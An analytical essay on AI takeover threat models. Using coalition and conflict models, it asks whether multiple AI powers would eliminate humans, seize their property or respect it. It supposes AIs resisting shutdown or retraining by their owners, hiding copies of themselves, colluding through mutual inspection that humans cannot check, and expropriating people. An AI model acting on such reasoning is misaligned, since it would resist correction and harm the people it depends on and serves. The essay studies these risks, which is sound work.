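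David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers two historical parallels in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The aristocracy is the better parallel, because it lost its position largely without anyone taking its land. The kings lost much of their power in open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. If AI systems took power from humans through open conflict, it would be easy to say who had broken the rules.

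### Owners who can give orders

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AIs do what their owners want, people can have AIs invest for them and need not fall behind. Davidson adds that competition among AIs may push their wages down to the cost of running them. The AIs would then have nothing to save, and humans would still control most of the spending.

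The paper's defenders reply that people who live on investments depend more on the state than people who can work. A worker who loses all their savings can earn more money, but a pensioner may starve. Securities laws also keep many ordinary savers out of private companies during their fastest growth. But such laws would restrict AIs at least as much, so this last point is better evidence for well-placed humans gaining power over other humans than for all humans losing it.

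In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter argued that three conditions would prevent most of the feared outcomes: AIs don't tell their owners serious lies, they don't get strong property rights before people have good reason to trust their values, and there is no global war. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions failing completely, and expected the one about AI rights to fail first. Companies might never give an AI formal rights but still let it make nearly all their decisions.

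Another reply from the authors' side concedes that everyone might have a loyal AI representative. It compares humans to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human agents who sincerely work for them. But other people in the city care only about growth or security, and the agents, who also have to look after monkeys, gradually become a small and poor constituency. Companies bid huge sums for the land and the government taxes it heavily. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell and then go broke paying rent, though their agents remain loyal throughout. The reply's author is unsure whether this could happen, because it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

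### Voters who can tax and regulate

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, considers the objection that such companies would come to control much of the economy. It replies that humans could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could tax AI companies and give the money to people who lose their jobs. It adds that such a tax might do less economic damage than a tax on people, because people may work less and take more leisure when taxed more, while AIs may have no clear concept of leisure.

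This works only while governments have a reason to do what voters want. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the danger of losing that reason to the situation in oil states, where a government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens. The same could be true of a government funded by AI companies. The paper therefore proposes introducing a tax on AI before governments lose that reason. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia shares a good deal of its oil wealth with its citizens, but they can't vote the government out. An AI tax could likewise leave people with resources but no say in government.

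People may also resist much earlier than these accounts suppose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to produce political movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflict before the technology has had its full effect, so that some trends stop or reverse. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But in the example above, a strike would threaten most of the government's revenue only in the early years, so people would have to see the danger while their work was still worth withholding.

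### Limits on competition

Punishment requires a rule and a breach, and so far there has been neither. Suppose the AI system that stole electricity from the human-owned grid had instead bought the grid at a price its owners were glad to accept. The other three systems would have nothing to punish. If AI systems went on to buy the waterworks, the farmland and the ports in the same way, humans would end up with plenty of money but own nothing that anyone else depended on. A top-level enforcer that only upheld property rights and contracts would protect each of these sales.

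To prevent this, someone would have to limit what competitors may do even when every party to a deal agrees. A limit might require human boards to review an AI executive's decisions, cap the share of essential infrastructure that AI systems may own, or reserve part of their income for people. Once such a limit exists, an AI system that ignores it is a defector like any other. Like Bostrom's tax, the limit has to apply everywhere, or firms will move to countries without it, as they do in Critch's story.

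Limits would also bring back the problem of small violations. Suppose AI systems may own at most half of the grid and they buy it one percent at a time. The fifty-first purchase breaks the limit, though it does hardly any more harm than the fiftieth, which was legal.

No fixed list of limits would be enough for long, because firms would find other profitable ways to replace people. A top-level body would therefore have to keep writing new limits as well as punishing breaches of the old ones. Humans would need a secure role in writing those limits from the start, while the economy still depended on their work.

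## Whom a coalition without an enforcer eliminates

Humans could help write such limits only while the AI powers chose not to combine and throw them out. Without an enforcer, any group strong enough to win can take everything from everyone else, and the winners can then turn on one another. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, later retitled *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed that this often stops before only one power is left, and worked out who remains.

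### Which coalitions last

In the model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate the rest. The survivors divide a fixed stock of resources in proportion to their power. An eliminated agent gets nothing and cannot join a later coalition. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners may then eliminate some of their own members.

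A coalition is winning if it has more than half of the power of everyone still present. It is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is self-enforcing and has more than half of the coalition's power. This definition refers to itself, but it works if one starts with the smallest coalitions:

- A single agent is self-enforcing, because it has nobody left to eliminate.
- A pair is not self-enforcing unless its members are exactly equal. The stronger one has more than half of the pair's power, so it eliminates the weaker.
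- A trio of unequal agents is self-enforcing if no member is stronger than the other two together. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of those two would be next, so it refuses.

Leaving ties aside, Acemoglu and colleagues proved that only one outcome is possible. If φ(N) is the coalition that ends up ruling a society N, then

φ(N) = the least powerful coalition X that is winning in N and has φ(X) = X.

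The condition φ(X) = X means that X is self-enforcing. If no smaller coalition meets both conditions, the whole society stays together. The least powerful coalition that meets both conditions prevails because members receive resources in proportion to their power. An agent with power 4 gets a third of the resources in a coalition with power 12, but only a fifth in one with power 20. Every member of the prevailing coalition therefore gets more there than in any other coalition that meets both conditions, and together the members are strong enough to impose this outcome.

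Great strength can be a disadvantage in this model. In one of the paper's examples, four agents have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest could dominate any two of the others, so none of them dares to join it against the rest. The three weaker agents have a combined power of 12 and eliminate it. In another example, the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, and the others eliminate the weakest agent. The remaining three can coexist because 10 is less than 4 + 7.

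### Three AI systems and the humans

Suppose three AI systems have power 20, 22 and 24, and humans act as one party with power 1. A winning coalition needs more than half the total of 67, or more than 33.5. Any two AI systems can win, but the stronger would then eliminate the weaker. Adding the humans to a pair doesn't prevent this. In a coalition of 1, 20 and 22, for example, the strongest member still outweighs the other two by 22 to 21. Only the coalition of all three AI systems can both win and last, so they eliminate the humans and then stop.

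If the humans have power 3, they can form a lasting coalition with the AI systems that have power 20 and 22. The strongest member can no longer dominate the other two, who have 23 together, and the coalition's 45 out of a total of 69 is enough to win. The three AI systems could still form a lasting coalition with power 66, but the two weaker systems prefer the smaller coalition because it gives them a larger share of all resources. The system with power 20 gets 44 percent instead of 30, and the system with power 22 gets 49 percent instead of 33. They therefore eliminate the strongest AI system, and the humans stay.

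The threshold is 2 because the two systems' strengths, 20 and 22, differ by 2. Humans need more than 2 to protect the weaker system from the stronger, and that protection makes a coalition with them safe to join.

Fear of being next can therefore stop elimination without an enforcer, and in both versions three parties remain. But this fear protects the weak only when they can tip the balance between stronger parties. The humans survive with about 4 percent of all power, while the agent with power 2 in the paper's second example is eliminated despite having about 9 percent, because the gaps in power between its rivals are 3, too large for it to close.

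More power doesn't always make humans safer either. If the AI systems stay at 20, 22 and 24, the outcome changes with human power as follows:

| Human power | Who remains | Who is eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | The three AI systems | Humans |
| Between 2 and 24 | Humans and the AI systems with 20 and 22 | The AI system with 24 |
| Between 24 and 66 | The three AI systems | Humans |
| More than 66 | Humans | The three AI systems |

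Above 24, humans are the strongest party without being able to win alone, so the others combine against them.

The calculation also assumes that humans act together. Suppose instead that they have split into three blocs with power 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2. The two larger blocs have a combined power of 2.3, which is enough to close the gap of 2. The weaker AI systems don't need any more human power than that, so they keep those two blocs and eliminate the smallest one along with the strongest AI system.

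Adding a fourth AI system with power 26 would bring the example closer to the four-power world. With humans at 1, the other three AI systems eliminate both the humans and the fourth system. With humans at 3, the coalition of 3, 20 and 22 is too weak to win. The humans instead rule with the systems that have 22 and 24, and this coalition eliminates the weakest and strongest AI systems. Humans again survive because their power exceeds the gap of 2 between the two systems they rule with.

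### When the process starts again

A small change in power leaves most lasting coalitions intact, but it could break the one that includes humans. That coalition's members have power 3, 20 and 22, so the strongest needs just over 23 to eliminate both of the others. If it grows 1 percent faster than they do in each period, it reaches that level in five periods. In the coalition of 20, 22 and 24, the strongest needs more than 42, which would take 57 periods at the same rate. The humans' partners would have to watch each other's growth closely.

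Losing a member can be just as dangerous. If one of three AI systems fails, the stronger of the remaining two can eliminate the other. Similarly, Crassus's death in 53 BC left Caesar and Pompey as the only members of Rome's First Triumvirate, and within a few years they were fighting a civil war. Acemoglu and colleagues found that under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. Among agents of nearly equal power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. Fifteen such AI systems would stay together, but if one failed, the remaining fourteen would shrink to seven.

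An agent that foresees this might try to change its power before anyone acts. When humans have 3, the strongest AI system would be eliminated unless it first pushed them below 2. The two weaker systems would want to prevent that and might even arm the humans. The strongest could also weaken itself, since Acemoglu and colleagues point out that agents may give up their guns so that others will accept them. If the system with 24 cut its power to 21, it would be safe, and the system with 22 would become the target. But others would have to be sure that it couldn't rearm, which is hard to verify for an AI that could hide copies of itself.

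### Binding promises and harder attacks

The humans with power 3 survive because the two weaker AI systems can't trust each other. If those two could make a binding promise, they would have 42 of the 69 units of power and could eliminate everyone else. Their shares would rise from 44 and 49 percent to 48 and 52 percent, and they would no longer need humans to keep the peace between them. Treaty bots and other ways for AI systems to bind themselves could therefore make humans less safe, unless humans are party to the agreement from the start.

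Making elimination harder can have the same effect. Suppose that a group needs 60 percent of the power present to eliminate the rest, instead of just over half. In a pair of AI systems with 20 and 22, the stronger has only 52 percent, so neither can eliminate the other and the pair is self-enforcing. Its 42 out of 69 is just over 60 percent, so it eliminates both the strongest AI system and the humans. The general result in the paper is that a higher threshold can produce a smaller ruling coalition, because it stabilizes small groups in which some members would otherwise have eliminated the others. Raising the threshold further helps the humans, who have power 3, only at some levels. At 68 percent, no pair of AI systems can win. All three together could, but the two strongest would then eliminate the third, so the third refuses to join and everyone stays. At 70 percent, the two strongest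 can no longer eliminate the third, so the three AI systems can safely combine and eliminate the humans. Above about 96 percent, the humans are safe again because even the three AI systems together cannot eliminate them.

### Hirshleifer's two conditions

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the side with more power always wins. The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, lets luck affect the outcome and asks when armed rivals can continue to coexist. By "anarchy" he means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include rival states, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and elephant seals fighting over females. He argues that such a system has its own order, in which each participant balances effort between production and fighting.

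The usual formula for such a contest gives the first party's chance of winning as

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns and m is the decisiveness of fighting. If one side has twice as many guns as the other, it wins 59 percent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, 80 percent when m is 2 and 97 percent when m is 5. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a higher m means less noise in the result. A variant of the formula gives one side extra weight for the advantage of defending.

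Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough. Suppose p₁ is the share of resources that the first party ends up with, both parties always spend the same fraction of their resources on guns, and one party starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, its lead falls to 1.41 to 1 after one round and 1.19 to 1 after two. If m is 2, the lead grows to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1. In this simple version, the lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1.

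Adding luck to the coalition model gives the same dividing line, at m = 1. Suppose everyone holds resources in proportion to power, and the AI systems with power 20 and 22 join humans with power 3 to attack the system with power 24. When m is 1, they win 45 times out of 69. If they win, the system with 20 gets 20/45 of everything, so on average it expects 20/69, exactly what it already has. The same is true of every member of any coalition. Even if fighting uses up no resources, a stronger coalition gains on average by attacking only when fighting is decisive enough, with m above 1, and it loses on average when m is below 1.

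Luck also makes humans a more attractive target. When m is 2, the attack on the strongest AI system succeeds only 78 percent of the time. The weakest AI system gets 35 percent of all resources on average if it joins this attack, but it has a 22 percent chance of ending up with nothing. If it joins the other two AI systems against the humans instead, it gets 30 percent almost for certain, so a cautious AI system might well prefer to attack the humans.

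Hirshleifer's other condition is that every participant's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. Decisive fighting threatens this as well, because it raises the return on fighting. Suppose two equal powers share resources worth 100, and each chooses the level of fighting that gives it the highest income. Once their shares have settled, each devotes a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources to fighting. When m is 0.5, that fraction is a third and each has an income of 33. When m is 0.8, it is two thirds and each has an income of 17. If each needs 20 to survive, anarchy fails once m passes 0.75. Adding rivals increases fighting and lowers each power's income. With m at 0.5, four powers would each devote 43 percent of their resources to fighting and have an income of only 14.

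When anarchy fails, it can turn into a hierarchy, with one party above the rest, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources for long. Fish in the open sea live this way, since their food moves too much to be worth defending. A hierarchy would give the world something like a top-level enforcer, but the party at the top would have no duty to protect anyone.

### What AI might change

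AI could make fighting more decisive. An AI system that found a flaw in a rival's software might use it against all of the rival's data centres within an hour and then run its own copies on the captured machines, so a small lead would quickly become a large one. Hidden backups and weapons that don't depend on networks would make fighting less decisive, because a system that lost most of its hardware could still recover or strike back. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and this might change with each new technology.

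The survival condition is probably harder for humans to meet than for AI systems. An AI system can shut down most of its copies in a bad year and restart them later, whereas people need food and clean water every day. AI could raise total output so much that every party is far above its minimum. But if AI systems used more and more land and electricity for an arms race, humans could fall below their minimum while every AI system stayed above its own, and anarchy might then continue among the AI systems without humans.

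Greater patience could also make war more likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient agents cooperate because they care about future punishment. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a reason for patient agents to fight: a war can settle for good a rivalry that would otherwise cost both sides something every year. Suppose that two equal powers divide an income of 100 and each spends 10 a year on arms, which leaves each with 40. A war would destroy half of one year's income, after which the winner would have everything and need no arms. On average each side can expect 25 in the year of the war and 50 in every later year. With δ as the weight on the next year, war is better when

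25 + 50δ/(1 − δ) > 40/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is above 0.6. If AI systems are as patient as Thompson expects, they might fight where human governments would have settled.

### Effort, cost and output

The coalition model may be harsher than a real contest because it assumes that power is fixed, that a coalition loses nothing by eliminating someone, and that the resources to be divided stay the same no matter who is left.

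In practice each ally decides how hard to fight and would like the others to do more, so free riding weakens joint attacks as well as joint punishment. Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, models groups that pool their efforts in a winner-take-all contest and then fight among themselves over what they produce with the prize. Free riding within the groups makes the contest less severe, which under reasonable conditions keeps alliances stable despite the later infighting. Free riding also changes Hirshleifer's result. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, notes that anarchy among unitary actors collapses suddenly when decisiveness passes a certain value above one, but finds that anarchy can survive higher values when there is free riding inside each group. More decisive fighting still reduces the number of groups that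 can last.

AI systems may not have this reluctance. Thousands of copies of one AI that share a single goal would have little reason to leave the fighting to one another, so each AI power might act as a single unit much more than a human state does. Separate AI powers in an alliance would still be tempted to hold back, but much less when fighting humans, who would be easy to defeat.

The losses caused by eliminating a party matter most when that party is the weakest, because the others gain least from eliminating it. In the first example, humans with power 1 receive 1/67 of all resources, or about 1.5 percent, and that is all the three AI systems gain by eliminating them. If fighting or lost production destroyed 2 percent of the total, the AI systems would do better to leave the humans alone. Eliminating the system with power 24 frees about 35 percent, which could justify a destructive war.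 But these figures assume that humans already own no more than their power would win them. If humans still owned 40 percent of the world's wealth, the AI systems would gain far more by taking it.

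## The dispute over whether AIs would respect human property

Several writers argue that humans would need no enforcer above the AIs, because AIs would protect human property as a by-product of protecting their own. Taking human property might leave the AIs worse off if it made each system's own property less safe, even if humans still owned 40 percent of the world's wealth and the gain looked large.

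### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere that has a use for their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check. Few would look for a place where people are short, stupid and sickly, or consult surveys of local values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not far ahead of humans, the best ones are capable and law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like people choosing a country to retire in, who have few skills to sell and so mostly need the locals to respect their savings.

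Hanson's proposal works only if robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. If they do, even a modest "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. Humans would then have resources and safety, but they would mostly be spectators with little say in what happens.

The LessWrong reply *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that AIs that share human values would in principle be far better. It compares the gains from trading with the world economy to what you would gain if it wanted above all to please you. That is a good reason to try to give AIs the right values, but in a multipolar world nobody chooses the values of every AI, and Hanson means his argument to hold for AIs whose values turn out badly. His post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep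 the peace with others who look and act differently.

Hanson says little about why powerful robots would keep to one law. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, suggests that law can stop the strongest coalition from taking what it likes if a majority, weighted by power, commits to siding with whoever is attacked. This requires no enforcer above the members. A member who wants to rob a minority must then persuade a majority to change sides at the same moment, and any member it approaches may report the plot, partly because the others might punish members who keep quiet.

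A plot is more likely to be exposed when there are more agents, because the plotter needs more partners. Suppose each agent the plotter approaches independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot. The chance of exposure is then 99.5 percent for a plotter that needs 50 partners, but 19 percent for one that needs two. In a world of four equal AI powers, a plotter needs only two partners to form a majority.

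Grace's other reason is that a successful robbery sets a precedent. The agents that join it end up in a smaller group that has already robbed one minority and will find it easier to rob another, and many of them can't be confident of being in the next majority.

Both reasons are weaker if society is clearly divided into humans and AIs. AIs that expect every other AI to side against humans don't need to plot in secret, and robbing humans may look like a special case that threatens nobody else. Grace therefore hopes for a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and warns against giving humans and robots separate laws.

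### Property as a focal point

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), develops the worry about precedent into an argument that AIs would leave human property alone. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. It doesn't depend on affection, shared values, equal strength or direct trade between the owners, so humans could stop working and live on rents and dividends. Robbing humans would make other owners fear being robbed next, and owners who expect to lose everything stop working and investing. Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property so that they also have something to lose. Even an AI that cares only about paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it might prefer this to a risky revolt.

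Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war against them. Assadi accepts that goodwill towards Alaskans is part of why they don't, but thinks the main reason is that doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy.

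Soviet Russia came close to such a collapse between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy does not explain the whole decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country needed. If AIs instead robbed humans who lived on dividends, output would fall only if other AIs feared the same treatment.

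A simple calculation shows how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. This multiplies each AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h). Suppose the precedent also gives each AI a chance π of later losing everything, which it would not otherwise have faced. The robbery pays on average only if

(1 − π)/(1 − h) > 1,

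which means that π must be less than h. If humans own 40 percent of all wealth, an AI gains unless the robbery creates a risk of more than 40 percent that it will be a later victim. If humans own 1 percent, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough to deter it. Precedent therefore protects humans better when they own a small share of a very rich world than in the early years, when they still own most of it. A slump after the robbery would make it less attractive too. But if π is close to zero, precedent protects almost nothing.

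Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why any AI would expect to be robbed next, after humans. He imagined weak, medium and strong AIs. If the weak ones still do useful work, the others have a reason to keep them, and the AIs could agree to rob only those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that the weak AIs will one day be obsolete too, but will still own what they have saved. Such an agreement would therefore threaten them, and later the medium AIs. This answer requires AI progress to continue long after humans become obsolete, so that even very good AIs expect better ones to overtake them.

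The strongest AIs might be sure that nothing will ever be able to punish them for taking human property. Assadi suggests that weaker AIs could deter them by demanding higher wages or going on strike. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could seize the strikers' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas human conquerors cannot fill seized land with copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centres before they were seized. Whether threatening to do so would work depends on how hard it is to break into a well-guarded computer, and neither claims to know.

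### Other places to draw the line

AIs could also settle on a different arrangement, and Assadi considers three. His argument fails if AIs would gain more from one of these arrangements than they would lose by switching to it.

If one superintelligence owned everything, it would have nobody to reassure. Assadi thinks this would take a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster because each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He gives this only a 5 to 10 percent chance, because the supply of chips would be nearly fixed during the explosion and the AI would have to generate all its own data. He expects a long period in which AIs are better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so AIs would become part of human institutions before outgrowing them. When he wrote this, models that could solve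 olympiad problems still struggled to book a flight. AI has improved quickly since then, so the period may be shorter than he expected.

Another possibility is that only agents with superhuman skill at coordination would have property. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they have reasons to hide what they know and can't always commit to what they'll do later. He adds that large differences in skill don't usually lead to robbery. Amazon uses legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it doesn't take his property. But the state would punish Amazon for robbing him, so the example supports the case for an enforcer at least as well as the case against one.

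Finally, AIs might respect one another's property but not humans'. Assadi thinks coalitions would more likely mix humans and AIs, since most ways of dividing the world never lead to war. He makes an exception if humans keep AIs as slaves, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there. Giving AIs rights would remove that grievance, but AIs could still tell who was human.

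Companies would also need a reason to build AIs that can demand wages. Assadi expects companies to train AIs that willingly repay their costs, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. On AXRP, Filan objected that a company that can do this can train an AI to do whatever the company wants, so property rights would hardly matter. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to align but later ones may drift away from human values, and property rights would protect humans if they do.

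### Respecting AI property but not human property

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs could easily respect one another's property without respecting human property. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, an AI could take what humans own without worrying its AI trading partners. In the calculation above, π would be close to zero. According to the supplement, all AIs would prefer taking human property to pretending that slow and comparatively stupid primates own most of the Earth.

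Unlike hens, humans would already own property under a law that AIs had followed for years, and they can make and understand offers. Assadi borrows Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. If they could, ants might clean pipes for pay.

Humans' legal ownership may not last. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how the arrangement would end, but people would soon hold nearly all the real power. Humans could defend their position much better than mice could, since they can argue, sue and hire AI lawyers, but those abilities help only if somebody enforces the courts' judgments.

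Filan raised a similar problem on AXRP, arguing that if precedent mattered as much as Assadi thinks, people who expect powerful AIs should already be treating pigs better, in case the AIs follow their example. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs may come after them. But people who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors more than almost anyone, and as far as Filan can tell, most of them are not vegetarians. This is some evidence that knowing the argument isn't enough.

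AIs may also have better ways to judge one another than by how they treat humans. If two AIs can inspect each other's minds, each can check directly whether the other plans to rob it. If that is too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a successor that both trust to represent their interests. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

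Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and a jointly built successor would raise the same trust problem as treaty bots. He may be right about the first powerful AIs but wrong about later ones. In that case, precedent would protect humans only until inspection became reliable, and humans might not know when that happened. If the AIs did build a joint successor, the world would have a top-level enforcer with no obligations to humans.

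### Owners who kept their own property safe

Slave societies show that one group can take everything from another for generations without making its own property insecure. In the American South, courts enforced contracts and deeds among free owners while treating enslaved people as property. White owners did not fear that they would be enslaved next, because the law based enslavement on race. On AXRP, Assadi recalls that someone compared slavery to tiger farming, which might be profitable for the farmer but is dangerous for the neighbours. Nat Turner's slave rebellion in 1831 alarmed Virginia's legislators enough that they debated abolition, but they kept slavery, which ended only after the Union defeated the slave states in a war.

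An example in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), supports the other side. The paper quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Lenders could not recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing a distinct minority thus hurt the trade of other people, including those with no reason to expect the same treatment. Humans might gain some protection from this effect if AIs lent them money or owned companies jointly with them. But the damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition, which used the seized assets to find more victims.

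Assadi also looks at conquests, which often brought together groups with no common law. British rule in India left some royal houses with their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. But these conquerors needed people to farm, pay taxes and help them govern, so the examples are weak evidence about what happens to people nobody needs.

The Cherokee were in a position closer to the one Assadi envisages for humans. Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could part with the rest without harm. Many did, and the Cherokee made treaties with the federal government, but Andrew Jackson's administration still expelled them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that the expulsion hurt Americans, because other tribes found their offers harder to believe and the wars with those tribes became worse. But white landowners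 did not start to fear for their own farms. One important difference between the Cherokee and Alaskans, whom the United States would not rob, is that the Cherokee were clearly distinguishable from other owners.

Tasmania is the only case in which Assadi thinks total expropriation was clearly in the conquerors' interest. British colonists there killed most of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors, whose descendants still live in Tasmania. Assadi attributes this to an extreme technology gap and a lack of authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually and worked in mixed organisations.

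That is plausible, but it is the condition that four large AI powers would be least likely to meet. They would be few and easy to tell from humans, and each could see that the others had the same interest in human property.

AIs could also take property without openly robbing anyone. Grace notes that it is easy to steal from minorities subtly under the guise of justice. Suppose AIs introduced a 2 percent annual tax on idle land, payable in land. Humans who could find no profitable use for their land would lose half of it in about 35 years. AIs that used all their land would have no reason to fear the precedent.

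### Trade while humans are useful

Salib and Goldstein propose a simpler motive: AIs would spare humans because they gain from trading with them. They begin with present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has reason to prevent this. This puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means disabling the other side. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down isn't credible, because humans would gain by breaking it. A grand peace contract would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

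One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small deals, such as computing power in return for a new medicine. A court can enforce each deal, and together the deals can make continued peace worth more than a successful attack. Both sides then do best by cooperating, but each would still attack if it expected the other to. Property also makes moderate sanctions possible, because an AI that owns something can pay a fine. The proposal still needs courts and police, at least to enforce the small deals, so it does not remove the need for an enforcer.

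Trade could continue even if AIs became better than humans at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Paying a slower accountant $300 saves her $200, because doing the return herself would mean giving up $500 of work. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the power plants and let people starve.

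Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. The most powerful ones "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking them. If humans had nothing but resources to sell, trade would protect them only until they had sold what the AIs wanted. An AI might also use its new rights to grow until it no longer needed humans. To prevent this, the law could ban AIs from investing in weapons and political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Somebody would then have to enforce these rules against AIs that were close to escaping all control.

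Where no government can punish an AI, people can still threaten to move production to a rival, and Thompson works out how patient the local AI must be for that threat to restrain it. Let S be what the local AI gets by taking everything once, T its yearly income if it takes a moderate amount, and s its yearly income after people have moved. With δ as the weight on the next year, moderation pays when

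δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, δ must be at least 0.5. The same condition applies to an AI without rivals if people respond to theft by producing less. People might protect themselves even from an AI that has only one chance to rob them. If they produce only enough for themselves, a sufficiently patient AI will pay them in advance to produce more.

Thompson's results depend on human output being valuable to the AI. If the AI could take over the zinc mines and run them as well as humans do, its yearly income after the theft would still be 6. The condition would then become 4δ ≥ 4, which no AI with δ below 1 meets, however patient it is. Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit harmful side effects such as pollution, but they would need to own something that the AI wanted and could not take.

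### How much leverage humans need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, combines human usefulness and the ability to fight back in one condition. Humans can stay better off than they were before AI, in a deal with an AI that doesn't care about them, only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x_h is the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
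- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At θ = 1 it doesn't need humans at all.
- γ is the damage that humans can do to the AI if the two sides fail to agree, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity.

The condition comes from comparing the AI's output with and without a deal. Its output is defined as 1 when it has all resources and full human help. If humans receive a share x and keep helping, the AI produces 1 − x. If the two sides fail to agree, it produces θ without human help and loses γ to the conflict, which leaves θ − γ. The AI therefore prefers a deal only if 1 − x > θ − γ, or equivalently x < 1 − θ + γ. Humans need x > x_h. A share can satisfy both sides only if x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

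Suppose humans need a share of 0.2 and the AI is 90 percent independent (θ = 0.9). If γ is 0.05, the AI would give up less than 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is not enough. If γ is 0.15, it would give up any share below 0.25, so a share between 0.2 and 0.25 could satisfy both sides.

In the second case, the AI keeps between 0.75 and 0.8, although it could produce 0.9 if humans did not exist. It gives up some output to humans to avoid a conflict, so it would gain by making itself harder to damage. Growth would have the same effect. If the AI's output tripled while the damage humans could do stayed the same, γ would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and no deal would keep humans above their old level.

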